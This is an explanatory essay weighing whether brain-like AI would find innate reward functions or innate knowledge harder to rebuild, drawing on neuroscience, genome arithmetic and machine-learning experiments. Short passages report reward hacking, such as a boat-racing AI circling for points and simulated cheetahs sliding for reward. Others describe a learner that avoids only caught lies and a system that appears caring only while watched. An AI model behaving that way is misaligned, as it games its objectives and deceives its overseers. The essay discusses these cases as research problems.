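# Innate reward functions or innate knowledge: which would be harder for AI engineers to rebuild?

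## What did evolution build into the brain, and what would it mean to rebuild it?

A human brain learns most of what it knows after birth. But the genome provides its basic wiring, the rules by which experience changes that wiring, reflexes, and signals such as pain and the pleasure of eating, which shape what the rest of the brain learns to do. Some AI researchers want to build brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that would learn and make decisions using algorithms similar in kind to the brain's. They would need a substitute for each thing the genome provides, and they disagree about which would be hardest to build.

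Adam Marblestone, who once worked on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team and now runs the research organisation Convergent Research, argued that AI has neglected training signals in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (December 2025). Machine-learning researchers like simple objectives, such as predicting the next word. Marblestone suspects that evolution built something far more elaborate, with different signals for different brain areas, switched on at different stages of development. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, agrees that people can do many things that language models cannot, but he does not attribute this to people's reward functions, the rules that score how good or bad a learner's situation is. He thinks a quite simple reward function would be enough to train a system far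 more capable than any human. The two men share a theory of the brain, and most of what Marblestone told Patel about where the brain's signals originate is Byrnes's work. They disagree only about how much of that system engineers would have to copy.

The dispute stems from the question of how people learn from far less data than AI models do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) by adulthood, while a leading AI model is trained on tens to hundreds of trillions. The model's total is at least fifty thousand times larger, and about a million times larger at the top of the range. A genome is much too small to hold the contents of a trained network, so Patel doubts that evolution closed the gap by training the brain in advance. He thinks it more likely that evolution found good loss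 functions (measures of error that learning reduces) and good hyperparameters (settings such as the number of layers in a network). He credits Marblestone with the emphasis on loss functions. Byrnes would look first to the learning algorithm.

### Four things a genome could supply

In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Marblestone divides modern AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and says the field has substantially mastered the first two but not the third. Describing a brain requires a slightly longer list of components.

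The brain's architecture and learning rule together form its machinery for learning. The architecture is the plan of what connects to what, and the learning rule determines how an error or a reward changes the connections. A baby born in Seoul and adopted in Stockholm grows up speaking Swedish because genes supply the machinery for learning a language but none of the words. This kind of machinery usually has an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some generalisations over others. For example, convolutional networks, an older design for recognising images, favour patterns among neighbouring pixels and treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the picture. But an untrained network has random connection strengths, so it cannot tell a cat from a lorry.

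Innate knowledge is information about the world, or about how to act, that is wired into the brain before any relevant experience. For example, a newborn can swallow milk. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) explains that a brainstem circuit has to activate dozens of head muscles in the right order, while adjusting to the infant's breathing, to keep milk out of the airway. An infant who had to learn that sequence by trial and error might die from a mistake.

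Training signals contain no such recipe. When a toddler touches a hot pan, the pain contains no information about pans, but the toddler learns something about pans because of it. This pain is a negative reward signal. A loss signal measures error, not how good or bad the outcome is. For example, if someone walking downstairs in the dark steps down for a stair that isn't there, the jolt corrects their picture of the staircase even if they aren't hurt. Evolution could not reward only survival and reproduction, because the signal would come too late, when the animal was already dead or childless. The Asterisk essay instead describes intermediate rewards for food, warmth, play and exploration, along with others that vary by species. Beavers may find it rewarding to pick up sticks. Young squirrels attend to acorns, and human infants to faces and voices.

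A developmental schedule determines when brain areas mature, when signals switch on or off, and when learning speeds up or slows down. Puberty is a familiar example. A child who finds kissing in films disgusting at nine no longer does at fifteen, and nothing the child was taught in between explains the change. Chen and Macosko list puberty among the triggers that change the strengths of competing innate drives.

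It can be hard to tell from the outside which of these things produced a given behaviour. The songbirds that Marblestone describes in Asterisk learn their song, though song looks like pure instinct in many birds. The young bird stores a memory of an older bird's song and sings thousands of rough attempts. Its dopamine neurons (cells that release a chemical involved in learning from reward) respond when a note comes closer to the remembered one or strays further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals and it performs the song as it stands. Evolution supplied a drive to match the tutor and a rule for when to stop practising, rather than the tune or the movements of the throat.

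### Reward, value and goal

Three things that everyday speech runs together under "what it wants" need separate names. Take a hungry person at six in the evening.

A person's reward function is the innate rule that scores her present situation. It uses the state of her stomach, her energy stores and the taste on her tongue, but it doesn't refer to kitchens or shops. Food in the mouth scores high when she is short of energy and much lower after a large meal.

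Her value function is a learned estimate of the reward still to come. The smell of frying onions pleases her before she has eaten anything, because dinner has followed it so often. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward, the standard way to acquire such an estimate is temporal-difference learning. Write *V* for the value of a situation, *r* for the reward that arrives next, and *γ* for a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. At each step the learner computes a prediction error,

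*δ = r + γV(next situation) − V(present situation)*,

and shifts its estimate of the present situation by some fraction of *δ*. Suppose a dinner is worth 10, the fraction is one half, and delay and whatever comes after dinner do not matter. The smell of onions starts with a value of 0. One dinner later it stands at 5, after a second at 7.5, after a third at 8.75. If the pan catches fire on the fourth evening and there is no dinner, the error is −8.75 and the value drops to about 4.4. Some dopamine neurons in the brain respond in a way that closely parallels this error, which is a large part of why many neuroscientists think that brains do something of the sort, though they quarrel over how much of it deserves the name "reinforcement learning".

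Her goal is to cook lentils by seven. It consists of concepts she has learned (lentils, the stove, the clock), which her genome does not encode. She adopts the goal because the imagined result has a high value.

The difference between reward and value matters most when an agent plans. As Byrnes explains in *Reward Function Design*, a brain-like planner generally uses its learned value function to estimate what might happen, and the reward function corrects that estimate only after the event. The two can therefore disagree, as they do over addictive drugs. Taking such a drug would produce a great deal of reward, but many people act on their learned values and refuse ever to try it because they do not want to become addicts. An alcoholic who takes disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, in effect edits his own reward function to agree with his values. Anyone designing a reward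 function has to account for the agent acting on its own learned approximation of that function.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems according to whether their parts do anything useful before learning. The learning subsystem starts without useful content and learns within a lifetime. It consists chiefly of the cortex (the folded outer sheet), the hippocampus, the striatum and the cerebellum, and he estimates that it makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired. It runs the reflexes and sends out the training signals.

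Genes still set the cortex's architecture, learning rules and hyperparameters, so this view does not treat the brain as a blank slate. Byrnes says he would accept even fifty thousand different innate learning algorithms in fifty thousand patches of cortex, provided that the early output of each was useless to the animal, though he doubts there are nearly that many. Chen and Macosko, who adopt Byrnes's division, place compassion and curiosity among the innate drives of the steering subsystem, alongside thirst and itch, so the division does not separate high motives from low ones as the discredited "triune brain" theory did with its reptilian core.

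One consequence is that each subsystem needs its own sensory processing. A mouse that sees a dark shape growing larger overhead should run, since the shape is often a bird. The visual cortex may learn to represent such shapes, but which neurons do so depends on what that particular mouse has seen, so genes can't specify a connection from those neurons to the escape circuit. The connection has to start from a detector whose position is known in advance. Mammals have one in the superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual centre in the midbrain that responds quickly to motion, faces and threats. The cortex handles what evolution could not have built in, such as the look of a neighbour's car. Taste has a similar arrangement, with one processing centre in the cortex and another in the brainstem.

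Innate reactions must still respond to learned concepts, and Byrnes proposes that learned predictors, which he calls thought assessors, make this possible.

Marblestone, the theory's best-known advocate after Byrnes, calls it "far from validated in its details". Chen and Macosko, who specialize in brain cells, use it to explain why the hypothalamus and brainstem contain so many more kinds of neuron than the cortex. However, their paper is a preprint that has not passed peer review, and they thank Byrnes for the idea of the subsystems and for help with the writing, so their support is not independent of Byrnes.

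Byrnes's claim about the cortex draws the most doubt. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reported brain scans suggesting that part of the visual cortex already distinguishes twelve categories of object, including birds and trees, in two-month-old infants. Infants that age have been awake for several hundred hours, which is long enough to learn something, so the scans do not refute Byrnes, but they leave little time for his learning algorithm to produce this result. Cortical neurons also respond to lines of a particular orientation in animals whose eyelids experimenters have kept shut since birth. Byrnes can reply that the cortex may be learning from practice data that the genome provides, because waves of spontaneous activity sweep the retina before the eyes open, and blocking them badly disrupts the visual cortex. That reply is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, because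 almost any early competence could then count as learning.

### What "harder" could mean

How hard it would be to reproduce what evolution put into the brain depends on which kind of difficulty we mean. A password, for example, is short, trivial to check, and easy to copy from anyone who has it, but it takes a great many tries to guess.

A reward function can be much shorter to write down than the knowledge a system learns from it. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned superhuman chess from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the two signs were swapped, the same program would become excellent at losing, so a tiny piece of code determines what a huge network learns to do. Patel suggested to Marblestone that each of the brain's reward functions might likewise take a single line of Python code. A thousand of them would then take up very little space, whereas a leading AI model's learned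 parameters fill terabytes.

Short code can still be harder to find than long code. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes AI practitioners who often revise a reward function by trial and error until the system behaves as they wish. Each trial requires training a learner and observing how it behaves. This may take an afternoon for a game-playing program. If the learner needs something like a childhood before its character shows, trial and error could be far too slow, even if the final reward function is only a few lines long. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years for its trials, during which animals with poorly working reward functions could die out.

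A faulty reward function can also be harder to detect than faulty knowledge. If a system has the boiling point of water wrong, someone can find out by asking it. A faulty reward function may look fine until the learner becomes good enough to exploit it. Chen and Macosko describe an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game by spinning in circles to collect power-ups, which earned more points than finishing the race. Byrnes gives a harder case, in which a programmer means to punish lying but can only punish the lies that somebody catches. The learner can't distinguish a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught.

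The last kind of difficulty is that engineers may have no existing source to borrow from. Pretraining, the stage in which a large model learns to predict mostly human-made data, draws on the great deal of knowledge that people have written down, but nobody has written down what the hypothalamus computes. Marblestone thinks that refining and testing Byrnes's theory would probably take very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. AI companies do borrow something from people when they fit reward models to human judgments of which answer is better, but it is an open question whether a record of what people approve of can stand in for the drives that made them approve.

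### Which reward function?

How hard a reward function would be to rebuild depends on what the engineers want it to achieve. A minimal reward function is just enough to train a generally intelligent system, whatever goals that system ends up with. A human-like reward function reproduces the innate drives behind human social and moral motives. Byrnes distinguishes three groups of drives: those that intelligence requires, the other human drives, and drives that no animal has ever had. For example, an engineer who wanted a machine to found and run companies might reward it according to the balance of a bank account. Nothing in the human brainstem resembles that rule, but it might still produce a machine that is very good at business.

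A human-like reward function would have to include, for instance, whatever makes loneliness hurt. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and intensify contact when the animals reunite, but this work covers only one drive in mice. Byrnes treats human social instincts as evidence that some reward functions produce agents that are not ruthless. He says he has made progress on how these instincts work but does not have all the answers.

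He thinks a simple reward function would be enough for great capability, but he has also spent years studying the drives behind human kindness, because he expects a powerful agent with the wrong reward function to be indifferent to whether people live or die. He and Marblestone disagree about the minimal reward function, specifically whether evolution's elaborate signals are what lets people learn so much from so little. They largely agree about the human-like reward function, and both think AI researchers should study how the brain's steering circuits give rise to social motives.

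Success would also be harder to verify for kindness than for a minimal reward function. Engineers can test a minimal reward function by giving the trained system difficult problems and counting how many it solves. They have no such test for kindness, because a system that cares about people and one that has learned to appear caring will behave alike while someone is watching.

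## How much can the genome specify, and where does the detail go?

DNA has four letters, so each one carries two bits. The human genome is about 3 billion letters long, which makes 6 billion bits, or roughly 750 megabytes. Patel told Marblestone the genome was 3 gigabytes, which is its size as a text file that uses a full byte per letter. The smaller figure strengthens his argument that a genome can hold little information.

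The brain's wiring is far bigger. Anthony Zador, in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), estimated how much space a complete list of its connections would need. Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, starts from about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 synapses (connections) each. An entry in the list has to name the neuron at the other end, and picking one out of 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. For 10¹⁴ synapses that comes to 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 460 terabytes, without recording how strong any connection is. The list is about 600,000 times too big for the genome. (Zador says at least a million times, which is slightly more than his own numbers give.)

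His colleague Alexei Koulakov considers only the cortex. In Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours*, he compares the cortex's information to 32 years of high-definition video and the genome's to about an hour, a ratio of 400,000. These are rough estimates, but a tenfold error would not change the conclusion. The worm *C. elegans* doesn't have this problem because it has only 302 neurons. A table of every possible connection between them needs about 91,000 bits, and the worm's genome has room for about 200 million.

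A much smaller estimate in this debate comes from the online dialogue *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, between the blogger Scott Alexander and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky assumes that 90 per cent of the genome is junk and that a tenth of the rest wires the brain, which leaves 7.5 megabytes. Neither fraction is a measurement, and one reader thought both were too high, in which case the errors might roughly cancel out.

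The 7.5 megabytes are the instructions for building a brain, and an adult's brain contains far more information than that. Yudkowsky guesses that the spinal cord alone does. Byrnes, commenting on the dialogue, imagines that the instructions include learning algorithms, network architectures, hyperparameters that vary by place and age, the reward function, other loss functions, and miscellaneous items such as reflexes and heartbeat control. So even if Yudkowsky's figure is right, it is only an upper limit on the size of the reward function.

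### Zador's case for innate behaviour

A genome that can't list the brain's connections has to contain rules for making them. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. Zador calls the mismatch between the small genome and the vast wiring diagram the "genomic bottleneck", and he argues that the genome still encodes a great deal of innate behaviour despite it.

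Zador's evidence comes mostly from young animals. A colt walks within hours, and spiders can hunt from the start. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents. Zador doubts that even a very clever learning algorithm could produce such skills from so little experience.

He also argues that evolution favours innate ability over learning when both lead to the same adult performance. Suppose one species starts life at 98 per cent of adult performance, while another starts at 50 per cent and needs a month of learning to reach the adult level. More of the first species' young survive that month, and its generations are shorter, so it outcompetes the second. Evolution favours learning when it leads to better adult performance, or when the world changes too fast for genes to keep up.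 A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

This makes a fair case that most animals inherit a lot, but it doesn't establish what they inherit. A deer mouse might be born knowing the digging movements, which would be innate knowledge, or it might be born with a taste for long tunnels and learn to dig them, which would make the taste a reward function. Fostering would not distinguish these two possibilities, so Zador's examples don't settle which kind of inheritance accounts for more of what animals can do.

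### A small network that writes a large one

Simple wiring rules produce grids and repeating modules, but these structures alone don't enable an animal to recognise a fox. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador and Koulakov, asked whether a compact set of rules could encode a skill.

The method uses two artificial neural networks. The large one does the task, and the small one represents the genome. Every neuron in the large network has a binary label, loosely modelled on the molecular tags that growing nerve cells use to recognise each other. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair sets all the connection strengths in the large network.

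To read handwritten digits, the large network needs 636,010 parameters. The researchers start it with random weights and train it briefly, on 10,000 images. Next they train the small network to reproduce the resulting weights as well as its size allows. Its imperfect copy becomes the large network's new starting point, and the cycle begins again. After 500 rounds the small network generates weights that work straight away. In the team's notation, they want a genome *G* that minimises

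*J = E₀(G) + γH(G)*,

where *E₀* is the large network's error before any training of its own, *H* is the size of the genome, and *γ* sets how much size counts against accuracy. In practice they fixed the size and minimised the error.

| Task | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after full ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
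| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Random guessing would score 10 per cent on each task. When the team shuffled the digit network's generated weights, accuracy fell to that level, so the skill depended on how the weights were arranged, not just on their general range. In the video game BeamRider, a network played nearly perfectly in its first few games even after 3,570-fold compression. The network controlling a simulated cheetah could be compressed much less, by 4.9-fold in the team's main example. But that cheetah ran normally from its first attempt, whereas cheetahs that started from random weights often learned to slide along on their chins or backs, which earned about as much reward as running.

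The results are weaker on sample efficiency, meaning how little experience a learner needs to reach a given skill. The compressed photograph network started ahead of a blank one but then improved at the same rate. A network with innate knowledge of digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than a blank one, apparently because it first had to unlearn the digits. Transfer from photographs to house numbers went better, with the small network doing as well as a direct copy of all the trained weights despite having 92 times fewer parameters. So a bottleneck can give a network a head start and sometimes keeps what generalises, but these experiments give little reason to think it explains why people learn from so little data.

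The best compression ratio, achieved in a simple video game, is also only about a hundredth of what Koulakov says the cortex requires. Shuvaev and colleagues could compress a skill only because they had first trained a large network on the task.

### Is the genome actually full?

Zador suspects that the genome's limited size is useful. A small genome has to encode general rules rather than details, much as a network with fewer parameters has less room to memorise its training examples. He points out that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so a far larger human genome could have evolved.

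The lungfish also suggests that storage space isn't what limits innate knowledge. If genomes can grow that large, and if much of the human genome is junk, then an animal that would have benefited from more innate knowledge probably had room for it in its genome.

Useful DNA has to be maintained as well as stored. Junk can mutate harmlessly, but natural selection has to keep removing copying errors from every stretch of DNA that does something. Each useful letter therefore adds to what selection must maintain, even if nothing caps the total number of letters. A bigger obstacle may be that animals can't write what they learn back into their DNA. A master toolmaker's children don't inherit the technique genetically, however much room there is in their genome. Shuvaev and colleagues' algorithm avoids this obstacle because every round copies what the large network has learned into the small one,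 which they acknowledge is biologically unrealistic.

If this reply is right, the size of the genome is weaker evidence than it first seems about why evolution left out most facts. Evolution may have had no quick way to put them in, or they may have gone out of date too fast. Engineers can copy a trained network's weights in full, so many of them see pretraining as a replacement for whatever evolution did put in.

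### One line of code per drive

Patel's thousand reward functions, at a line of Python each, would fit in the genome. A thousand lines of 80 characters make 80 kilobytes, about 1 per cent of Yudkowsky's 7.5 megabytes. Marblestone agreed with the idea and added that evolution needs to specify only a crude trigger for a drive, such as something small and dark skittering towards the body. Learned predictors can then extend the reaction to the word "spider".

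But a line of Python is short partly because it relies on code somewhere else. In Marblestone's example, the line checks whether the superior colliculus detects something skittering while the skin has goosebumps. The genome also has to build the circuit that recognizes skittering. Patel raised this problem, noting that fear of spiders and love would both need to connect to the same innate visual system. Marblestone agreed that it was complicated, and therefore expected a large share of the genome's wiring instructions to go to the steering subsystem. Patel asked how many letters of DNA that would take, and Marblestone didn't know.

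Fitting into the genome is also a very easy test to pass. The small network that achieved 94 per cent on handwritten digits has 1,973 parameters. At four bytes each, they take up about 8 kilobytes, so 7.5 megabytes would hold about 950 such skills. This arithmetic rules out a genome that stores a trained brain connection by connection, but it does not show that the genome mainly encodes reward functions rather than compressed knowledge.

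### What the cell atlases counted

Marblestone's better evidence comes from counts of cell types. Biologists can now measure which genes are active in each of millions of cells at a time, then group the cells with similar patterns. Four papers published in 2023 used such methods to map the whole mouse brain. Chen and Macosko, whom Marblestone names among the researchers behind these maps, say the papers identified thousands of distinct cell populations.

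Surprisingly, the atlases showed the greatest diversity of cell types below the cortex, in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum. Decades earlier, Richard Masland, who studied the retina, had estimated that the cortex might contain as many as 1,000 cell types. Different areas of the cortex largely share the same types, with modest local changes, as do different parts of the cerebellum, striatum and hippocampus. But most of the small clusters that make up the hypothalamus and brainstem have types of their own.

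Chen and Macosko express this in a 2026 preprint as a scaling law, in which the number of cell types grows as the number of neurons raised to a power *k*. In the learning subsystem, *k* is below 1, so regions grow mainly by adding more cells of existing types. In the steering subsystem, *k* is above 1, so the number of cell types grows faster than the number of neurons.

Patel asked why each reward function would need its own kind of cell. Marblestone answered that genes can wire one particular neuron to another without any learning only if the two can recognise each other, most likely by different proteins on their surfaces. A learning network needs few such labels. He said the code for an eight-layer transformer (the design behind today's language models) is hardly longer than the code for a three-layer one.

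Some of these cells seem to produce drives. Experimenters have caused thirst, itch, nausea and the feeling of social isolation in rodents by stimulating specific groups of these cells. Chen and Macosko also cite case reports of people who felt despair, shame or extreme generosity when doctors stimulated their midbrain or hypothalamus.

The atlases are decent evidence that the genome specifies the regions below the cortex in the most detail, but much weaker evidence that it mainly specifies reward functions there. The same regions control breathing, arousal and body temperature. Swallowing is one of hundreds of fixed behaviours that the preprint attributes to them, and an engineer can leave it out of an AI that has no throat. The retina also has dozens of cell types in precise circuits, and its job is to process images. Any circuit that evolution wired in advance seems to have a variety of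 cell types, whether or not it computes a reward.

The number of cell types also doesn't measure how hard something is to engineer. In the brain, a special cell type works as an address that lets one neuron find another, but a programmer can get the same result by naming a variable. Something with few cell types can also be hard to engineer. The cortex reuses a fairly small set of them, and Marblestone may be right that it is simple to specify, but it is still hard to copy because, as he says himself, nobody knows what learning algorithm it runs.

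### Is the cortex blank at birth?

Byrnes's theory requires the cortex and its partners to start without useful content, but Zador rejects the picture of the brain as a blank slate with a general-purpose learning algorithm. He points to rat pups, which form a map of space in the hippocampus the first time they explore outside the nest. Human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first see them. *Complex computation from developmental priors*, another attempt to model how a genome unpacks into working circuits, lists the recognition of face-like objects in the womb among the behaviours that development seems to hard-code.

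Zador and Byrnes disagree less about the rat pups than they seem to. Zador says the tendency to form maps is innate while the maps are learned, and he calls the innate part scaffolding. Byrnes would call it an architecture and a learning rule, which his theory allows. Faces are harder for Byrnes to explain. An infant's preference for faces could come from the superior colliculus, which could make the infant look at them long enough for the cortex to learn. Telling one face from another is a finer skill, and Byrnes has to attribute it either to innate circuits elsewhere or to very fast learning.

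Byrnes can again reply that the cortex learns from spontaneous activity before the eyes open. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) describes an experiment that tested whether fish need this kind of learning. Researchers blocked all neural activity while the fish developed. As soon as they let it resume, the fish could swim and respond appropriately to what they saw. Genes can evidently wire a path from eye to muscle without learning. But Byrnes already expects genes to do this in the brainstem, and fish have no mammalian cortex.

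Work from 2025 on brain organoids, small clumps of neural tissue grown from stem cells, fits Byrnes's view less well. It found preconfigured patterns of activity in the organoids, which have no eyes, ears or body to learn from. This counts against the idea that young brain tissue has purely random connections. But the patterns fall far short of innate knowledge, since they need not represent anything. Byrnes claims that the early output of the cortex is useless to the animal, and organoids can't test this because they aren't part of an animal.

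People also disagree over whether particular adult abilities are innate. Yudkowsky cites a puzzle in which people must decide which cards to turn over to check a rule. They do badly when the rule concerns numbers and colours, but well when it concerns under-age drinking. The usual explanation is that evolution gave us a cheater detector, which Yudkowsky says would have to fit into the 7.5 megabytes. Commenters on the dialogue thought the drinking rule might simply make more sense to people. One tried the puzzle on text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI language model. It failed the abstract version all ten times, but got nine out of ten right when the rule was about keeping hands off hot stoves. The test was small and informal, but the model has no genome and still showed a similar gap, so the gap in people is poor evidence for a detector.

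On the whole, the evidence suggests that the cortex starts with a good deal of structure and perhaps a little content. That counts against the strict version of Byrnes's theory, but it would give engineers little more to rebuild unless learning can't supply that content.

### Why a short description can be hard to find

The human genome is public, so engineers already have a copy of whatever reward function it encodes, but they can't read that function directly from the DNA. The DNA specifies proteins, the proteins guide the growth of cells, and only the finished neural circuits compute a reward. To learn what a stretch of DNA contributes to someone's motives, a researcher has to trace that whole chain.

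A short rule can also take a vast amount of computation to carry out. Zador gives the example of a rule that amounts to "find the network that plays Go best."

Even a single line of code is too long to find by trying every possibility, because 80 characters at eight bits each have 2⁶⁴⁰ possible versions. A search can succeed only if the searcher can tell which failures come closest. Shuvaev's team had a trained network to compare with, so in each round they measured how far off the small network was on individual connections. In evolution, the only feedback was births and deaths, and Yudkowsky notes that even a rather good mutation needs hundreds or thousands of generations to spread through a population. An engineer looking for the few lines behind human curiosity has no finished version to compare with.

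## Can training on human data replace innate knowledge?

Engineers can copy a trained network like any other file, which makes innate knowledge look like the easiest part of the brain to replace. The argument has four premises:

1. Innate knowledge is about the world and how to act in it. For example, a ball still exists after it rolls behind a sofa.
2. People have recorded the same world in text, pictures and video.
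3. A network that learns to predict these recordings has to pick up much of the same knowledge.
4. Engineers can give a new system what that network has learned.

If all four are true, nobody has to work out how evolution stored innate knowledge. This argument applies only to knowledge, and learning people's values from the same recordings raises other problems.

### Pretraining as a crude evolution

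Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, calls pretraining "crappy evolution" in his conversation with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025). A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth, so it must inherit much more than a learning rule. Karpathy doesn't know how to rerun evolution, but a network that learns to imitate internet documents also ends up with a lot of built-in knowledge, and reinforcement learning can start from there.

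At OpenAI, Karpathy had worked on an agent without such a starting point. It was supposed to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse, but it pressed keys and clicked more or less at random, so it hardly ever earned a reward it could learn from. Developers now build such agents on top of language models, and these agents are far more competent. The early agent had rewards to pursue, but in Karpathy's account it lacked the representations that pretraining supplies.

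Patel objected that evolution gives us an algorithm for finding knowledge, not really the knowledge itself, which sounds different from pretraining. Karpathy thought this was a fair challenge and replied that during pretraining a network picks up facts and also develops circuits for solving problems and for learning from examples in its prompt. He would like to remove much of the factual knowledge and keep the rest as a "cognitive core", because he suspects that models rely too heavily on what they remember. If Patel is right, the first premise describes only a small part of what evolution supplied, and engineers who replace the knowledge still need a good way of learning.

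Zador made a similar comparison in 2019, suggesting that supervised learning in artificial networks might as well be called "supervised evolution", since it has to do the work of both evolution and lifetime learning. But he noted that engineers who reuse a trained network usually copy all or most of its connections, while an animal inherits only what fits through the genomic bottleneck. He thinks the bottleneck may favour general wiring rules, such as those that give the visual and auditory parts of the cortex quite similar wiring. Language models have since proved useful for a huge range of tasks, so full copies can evidently generalise well, but we can't tell from this whether a more compressed inheritance would do better.

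Zador also doubted that children could learn the way networks did at the time, because those networks needed so many labelled examples. One had trained on more than 10 million pairs of questions and answers. A child would have to ask a question every second, day and night, for almost four months to get as many. This objection largely doesn't apply to the video and chick experiments that follow, because their networks learned about objects without using labels.

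### Physics from a week of video

Some psychologists think people have innate or very early "core knowledge" of objects, space, numbers and other agents. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, asked whether a network could learn the core knowledge of objects from videos.

They used V-JEPA, a video network developed at Meta. Its encoder, *f*, turns video into a representation, which is a set of numbers. Its predictor, *p*, then guesses the representation of a part of the video that the researchers have hidden. Training reduces the error

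*‖p(f(visible part)) − f̄(hidden part)‖₁*,

where the double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences, and *f̄* is a copy of the encoder whose weights follow the original's as a running average. The network doesn't have to reproduce every pixel, so it can ignore unpredictable details such as the flicker of leaves.

After training, the same error measures surprise. The researchers show the network two clips that are identical except that something impossible happens in one. For example, a ball might roll behind a screen and never reappear. The network passes if the impossible clip produces the larger error. Guessing would be right half the time.

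V-JEPA passed 98 per cent of the time on IntPhys, a set of clips, without any training on the task. On two other sets it passed only 66 and 62 per cent of the time. All three are best-case figures, because the researchers used whichever length of preceding video gave the highest score for each property they tested.

The network needed little video but a lot of repetition. A version that learned from 128 hours of tutorials scored above 70 per cent on every property the team considered in that comparison. But the researchers kept the amount of computation fixed, so this version processed the equivalent of 30 years of video and went through each hour about 2,000 times.

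Even the better-trained versions did no better than untrained networks on some properties, including whether solid objects can pass through each other and how they collide. Garrido and colleagues suggest several reasons: the network processes only three or four seconds of video at a time, collisions may be rare in its training videos, and a learner may have to handle objects to understand how they interact.

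The choice of error to reduce may also matter. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels instead of representations, scored only slightly above untrained networks. It had trained on different videos, which may explain some of the gap, but the result fits Marblestone's view that AI researchers should pay more attention to loss functions. But V-JEPA's loss function didn't need careful tuning. Hiding random pixels instead of large blocks lowered its IntPhys accuracy by only about 5 points.

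A harder test, IntPhys2, gave a much worse result. Its clips have changing light, natural obstructions and sometimes a moving camera. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA network on 472 hours of video from head cameras worn by three young children. They compared it on IntPhys2 with three existing networks, including the 128-hour network from the earlier study.

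| Network | Training video | Accuracy on IntPhys2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's head cameras | 50% |
| VideoMAE | Children's head cameras | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of tutorials | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 1.73 million hours from mixed sources | 52% |
| People | None | 96% |

All four networks scored at or barely above chance. V-JEPA 2 trained on over 3,600 times as much video as the network in the first row and gained almost nothing from the extra video, so more video of the same kind probably wouldn't have fixed these networks. The physics learned by the network trained on 128 hours of video also didn't carry over to messier scenes.

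This still doesn't show that the networks failed because they lacked innate knowledge. Each child wore the camera for only about two hours a week, so the recordings leave out most of what the children saw, as well as everything they felt when they pushed or dropped something. Su and colleagues also found that a network's surprise rose and fell in much the same way during possible and impossible clips, so a little noise could change the result. Some of the failure may therefore come from how they measured surprise.

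The two studies together support a weak version of the third premise. A network trained on prediction can learn some physics that nobody built in, but what these networks learned in 2025 was fragile.

### Chicks and networks that grow up with one object

The efficiency of networks and animals is hard to compare when they learn from different things, so Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University gave newborn chicks and artificial networks the same surroundings.

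The chicks hatched in darkness, and each then spent a week alone in a chamber where a screen showed a single object turning back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, one screen showed the first object, often from new angles, and another showed an unfamiliar object. Chicks like to stay near the object they grew up with, so the researchers could tell from a chick's position whether it recognised the object. The chicks recognised it across all 11 new ranges of angles.

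Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, rebuilt the chamber in a video-game engine and recorded 80,000 images from the viewpoint of a virtual animal moving around in it. They used these images to train vision transformers, which have few built-in assumptions about space. The main version learned to give similar representations to images that came within 300 milliseconds of each other, since those usually show the same thing. All but the smallest of these transformers recognised the object from new angles at least as well as the chicks did.

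Each transformer trained on only one object, but it went through its 80,000 images 100 times, which makes 8 million viewings. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a newborn animal receives about 430,000 images on its first day, if its visual system learns ten times a second and it sleeps half the time. At that rate, a chick would receive about 3 million in a week. Nobody knows the right way to count a chick's images, but on this estimate the transformers were not hugely less efficient than chicks.

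The transformers had help that the chicks lacked. To get an answer from a transformer, the researchers trained a final layer on labelled images of both objects, usually from 11 of the 12 ranges of angles. The chicks got no labels and didn't see the second object until the tests began. Transformers still performed about as well as chicks when the final layer learned from just one range of angles. For transformers tested without any labels, the researchers report only that the result was better than chance.

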